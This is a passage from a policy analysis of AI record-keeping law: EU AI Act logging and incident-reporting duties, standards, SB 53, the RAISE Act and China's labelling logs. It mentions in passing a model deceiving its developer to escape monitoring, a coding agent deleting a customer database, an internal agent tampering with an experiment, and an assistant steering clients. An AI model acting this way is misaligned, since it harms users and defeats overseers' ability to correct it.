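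Whoever controls the logs therefore has to keep them. If a hiring tool runs on the developer's servers, the duty falls mainly on the developer, and if it runs on the employer's, mainly on the employer. An employer that switched logging off would have no logs to keep, but it would probably still break the law. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions, and those instructions have to explain how to collect and store logs. Whether the employer broke the law would depend on how clearly the developer wrote them.

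The Act sets a longer minimum for records of the system itself. Under Article 18, the developer must keep technical documentation, including where the training data came from and how the system has changed, for ten years after the system goes on the market. The shortest minimum applies to the records with the most personal data, which is a sensible way to tier retention. Regulators can demand both kinds of record, but an injured person would usually need a court order to get either.

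### Two logs for one hiring tool

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI system used in employment is high-risk, so software that only books interview rooms would probably not count.

Suppose 400 people apply for an accounting job. A tool scores each application out of 100, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 65. One applicant, who has a degree from Ghana, gets 61. Unknown to her, the software that extracts text from applications failed to read her degree. The tool's log could look like either of these:

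| Subject | Minimal log | Thorough log |
|---|---|---|
| Use | When the batch started and ended | The time of each score |
| Input | A file number | The application as the model received it, and the job criteria |
| System | The product's version number | Versions of the model, prompt, settings and text-extraction software |
| Output | Error messages | The score, its components and the cut-off |
| Human review | The account that approved the shortlist | Who reviewed each case, what they saw, what they changed and why |
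| Protection | An ordinary file | A hash chain, with the latest hash held by an outsider |

The minimal log would correctly record that the batch finished without an error, but an investigator could not tell from it whether the software had misread the application, the model was biased or the employer had raised the cut-off. With the thorough log, the investigator could open the saved input and see that the degree was missing.

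AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends giving each dataset and training run its own identifier so that engineers can trace a fault in the model to the data. The Act does not clearly require this much detail in a log. A regulator might reject a minimal log as useless for identifying risks, but a developer could argue that it meets the wording of Article 12.

To prove discrimination, an investigator would need the scores of all 400 applicants and some information about their ethnicity or sex. A new Article 4a lets companies process sensitive data under strict conditions to find and correct bias, but they must delete the data when they have corrected the bias or when its retention period ends, whichever comes first. This protects applicants' privacy, but it also means that a company that fixes a biased tool must delete some of the evidence of the bias.

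Whether six months is long enough depends on the country. In Germany, a rejected applicant normally has two months to complain to the employer and another three to sue, so a log kept for six months would usually still exist when the lawsuit began. French law allows five years to sue from the time the discrimination comes to light. A longer period would seem "appropriate" there, but an employer could keep the log for only six months until someone objected.

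Human review can also exist only on paper. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2* notes that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends evidence of who the reviewer was, what should have made them intervene and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The chart would look the same whether a manager approved all 400 scores in 90 seconds or spent a week on them.

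### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadlines in the European Commission's *Article 73* page run from when the developer or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
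| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

Developers can initially send an incomplete report of a serious incident. These incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so systematic discrimination by a hiring tool could count. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template on September 26, 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025), almost two months after the Act's deadline.

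The developer must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is the Act's closest equivalent to sealing off a crash site, and it could preserve a model version that the developer would otherwise overwrite. But an ordinary update made before anyone noticed the harm would be lawful. In the advice incident, the developer had already updated the model by the time the regulator arrived.

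A company with poor logs is also less likely to discover incidents it would have to report. The Act limits this advantage by requiring developers to monitor their systems after sale, and deployers to tell the developer immediately when they identify a serious incident. Neither duty helps much when the harm is hard to recognize, for example when it reaches the person affected as an ordinary rejection letter.

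Under *Chapter XII* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a developer or deployer that breaks its logging duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. This fine does not cover Article 73, which requires developers to report serious incidents, so the penalty for failing to report depends mainly on national law.

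In the earlier model, the threat of a fine of a little over 2.5 million was enough to make a developer keep full records if an inspector checked every year. Ignoring the exchange rate, a €15 million fine would be enough even if inspectors checked only one developer in five each year. For a start-up with €10 million in turnover, however, the maximum fine would be €300,000. A fine can also only make a company keep the records the law requires, which might be just the minimal log.

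### Sixteen more months, and an exemption

The logging duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

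Article 73 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since August. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so probably nobody has to report anything until December 2027. The delay also weakens the Product Liability Directive. Until Article 12 applies, a court cannot use the absence of the logging it requires to presume that a product is defective.

A system that is already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its developer significantly changes its design. A single sale before then also exempts later copies of the same type and model. A developer could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without adding logs. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, August 2, 2030.

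The exemption may not last long, since developers update AI products often and a new underlying model would presumably count as a significant change. But a developer that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to describe its updates as minor, and the authorities would have no Article 12 logs to check that description against.

### Two standards for one article

In the EU, following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that does so complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. Two standards, one international and one from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), would add detail to the logging requirements in Article 12 of the EU AI Act. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the CEN standard connects it to the Act.

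| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | How to design a logging system | Which events to log for the AI Act, and in how much detail |
| Contents | Triggers, contents of entries, storage, access and a sample data structure | Levels of traceability, events for each purpose in Article 12, retention and biometric systems |
| Status | Final draft by June 2026 | Draft open to comments and a vote since May 28, 2026 |
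| Planned European publication | June 14, 2027 | May 30, 2027 |

*EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, summarises an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970. Under that draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention would each trigger logging. An entry about a failure would contain the error code, its severity, any retries, how the system recovered, times and component identifiers. This should work well for broken software but looks weaker for a hiring tool that gives a good candidate a bad score without raising an error.

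The draft also doesn't set a log format, so an investigator comparing two developers' logs might first have to convert one to the other's format. US carmakers could also choose their own format until Part 563 set a standard one.

Two provisions in the European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, could help investigators. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen, so a log could record that a client's approval never arrived. If a harm would be irreversible, the company must also keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which could take far longer than six months.

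Its definition of traceability is less ambitious. The logs must let an authority or the developer verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A biased hiring tool could meet both conditions and still be biased. The definition also doesn't provide for a rejected applicant to make these checks.

Both texts could still change, and the timetable has slipped before. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked for the high-risk standards in 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. If prEN 18229-1 appears on schedule, developers of hiring tools will have six months to adapt to it. The presumption of conformity will apply only once the Commission has cited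 the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

### How a voluntary standard can gain force

No US law requires a company to follow ISO/IEC 24970, but the standard could still matter in a US negligence case. The argument runs like this:

1. Courts accept published standards and common practice as evidence of how much care is reasonable.
2. Once competitors follow a logging standard, a company that ignored it has to explain why.
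3. Customers and insurers anticipate this and write the standard into their contracts, which makes it more common and the argument stronger.

Courts can even require a precaution that an industry has not adopted. In *The T.J. Hooper*, decided in 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the US coast. With working radios, their crews could have heard the storm warnings and taken shelter. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable even though most tugs had no such radio. Since 2018, Ohio has instead rewarded precautions by giving companies a defence against data breach lawsuits if their cybersecurity programmes reasonably conform to a recognised standard.

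The weak point is causation. A radio would have kept the barges out of the storm, but a missing log rarely causes the harm it would have recorded. A client of the advisory firm would have to show that proper logging would have prevented the loss, which is plausible if the standard requires a company to review its logs as well as store them. A firm that checked its logs every week might have noticed the steering in the first week, so a client who lost money in the fifth would have a good argument.

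Negligence law is therefore more likely to give force to a standard's monitoring rules than to its storage rules. Discovery rules and burdens of proof matter more for a log that nobody would have read until after the accident.

### Rules for the largest models

Other laws apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed. The Commission has been able to enforce the Article 55 duties since August 2026.

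California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble it, takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Model documentation, evaluations, safety measures and incidents | Safety framework, a report on each new model, and incident reports | Largely the same as California |
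| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours in most cases |
| Retention | 10 years for model documentation, 5 for incident records | 5 years for the unredacted text of redacted documents | Largely the same as California |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, for breaking the underlying law | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

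The EU code would produce the most useful evidence of the three. Its incident reports should include a root cause analysis, with the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs that produced them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission's template follows this part of the code. However, the code sets no minimum period for keeping ordinary conversations. A developer that deletes them after 30 days and learns of the harm on day 40 may no longer have the inputs and outputs that the report should include.

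The Commission has also said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure developers a little, but it is a much weaker protection than the US limits on using cockpit recordings in court.

SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risks. Its reportable incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. A chatbot giving one person fatal medical advice would normally not be a reportable incident. The five-year retention rule applies when a developer removes trade secrets or security details from a document before publishing it. The rule preserves what the company wrote about its model, which could help prove that the company knew of a danger, but it does not preserve records of the model's behavior.

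New York's legislature originally passed a stronger rule that would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law and seem to have removed this requirement. It would probably have helped investigators more than anything else in either state's law.

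### China's log of unlabelled content

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden metadata that identifies the service and the file. A company can provide a copy without the visible label if a user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The company must then log who received the copy and keep that log for at least six months.

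This duty applies only when a file becomes easier to pass off as genuine, but it should produce useful evidence. Police who find an unlabelled deepfake could use the log to identify the account behind it. Chinese services generally have to verify their users' identities, which makes the log more useful to investigators but also more dangerous for anyone who needs anonymity. The log does not have to record what the user asked for or why the model generated it.

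China's Cybersecurity Law separately requires companies that run online services to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs record technical operations and security events, so they may not include prompts or answers.

### What falls outside these rules

Investment advice is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so the AI Act would not require the advisory firm to keep its assistant's logs. But other law requires EU investment firms to keep records of their services and of communications about client orders for five years. An investigator might therefore have the conversations, but not the documents the assistant retrieved or a record of the model version.

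Agents that write software, shop or manage someone's email are usually under no such logging duty. If a coding agent deleted a company's customer database, the AI Act would not have required a log of the agent's commands. The 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI" only as a category for organisations applying to assess high-risk systems, and this does not make agents high-risk.

The Act's dependence on intended purpose also creates an odd result for general assistants. If an employer ranks job applicants with an ordinary chatbot that its developer never offered for recruitment, Article 25 can make the employer the "provider" of a high-risk system because it changed the system's purpose. The employer would then be responsible for building logs into a product it does not control.

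The Act's logging duties also mostly exclude systems used only inside an AI lab. The Act exempts research and development before release, and its listed uses don't include writing a lab's code or running its experiments. But it does cover systems that a company builds for its own use, so a lab that screened job applicants with its own tool would need logs.

California comes closest to covering AI systems that developers use internally. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They do not have to keep the logs behind the summary. If an internal agent tampered with an experiment, investigators would depend on whatever the developer had chosen to record.

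### The cost of compliance and the case for delay

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that complying would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Having someone verify compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500. A supporting study led by the think tank CEPS produced a higher figure of €29,277, including €4,390 for documentation and record-keeping. It also estimated that a company with no quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up.

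Another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, used the study to argue that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS replied that this misused their numbers, partly because most AI systems would not be high-risk and many companies already had a quality management system.

These averages are a poor guide to logging costs today. They date from before ChatGPT, when a typical system might have scored a short form. The operator of the busy agent in the earlier example spent about $1.8 million a year on complete logs, while a minimal log for a hiring tool could cost almost nothing. The cost of Article 12 therefore depends heavily on what the standards end up requiring.

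That uncertainty was industry's best argument for delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first but proposed a delay that November. The European Parliament and Council accepted that late standards and missing national authorities would have made compliance much more expensive. A developer that built its own logging system in 2026, for example, might have had to rebuild it in 2027.

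In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the delay and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency. Critics also pointed out that companies had influence over the writing of the standards, whose lateness caused the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found in 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee writing the standards came from companies or consultancies. Nobody has shown that these members worked slowly on purpose, and AI standards are difficult to write.

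The case for waiting seems strong for requirements such as accuracy, where a developer needs to know which measurements will count. It is weaker for logging, because a developer can save the time, version, input and output of each decision without a standard. Lawmakers could have required a short list of these fields on the original schedule and left the details for later. They did reject the Commission's proposal to tie the start date to the standards, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

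### What would be left after eight months

Harm from AI can take a long time to notice. Suppose an investigator arrives eight months after it happened, and each company has kept its records only for the legal minimum:

| Duty | What the investigator would find | Likely value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 19 and 26 | No logs | None, although a thorough log could have settled the cause earlier |
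| Article 18 | Technical documentation | Good for tracing changes and training data, poor for individual decisions |
| Article 73 | A report and the results of an investigation, if the company noticed in time | Potentially high, but dependent on the company's own account |
| EU code of practice | Model documentation, and an incident file if there was a report | Good for the model, uncertain for the conversation |
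| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and reports | Useful for showing what the developer knew or promised |
| China's labelling measures | No log of recipients | None, although it could have identified a user earlier |

A longer minimum retention period for every log would help, but it would also keep millions of harmless conversations. Requiring extended holds from the first credible complaint would be cheaper. Once the rejected applicant wrote to the employer, the employer would have to save her application, her score and the other 399 scores until a regulator or court had dealt with the matter.
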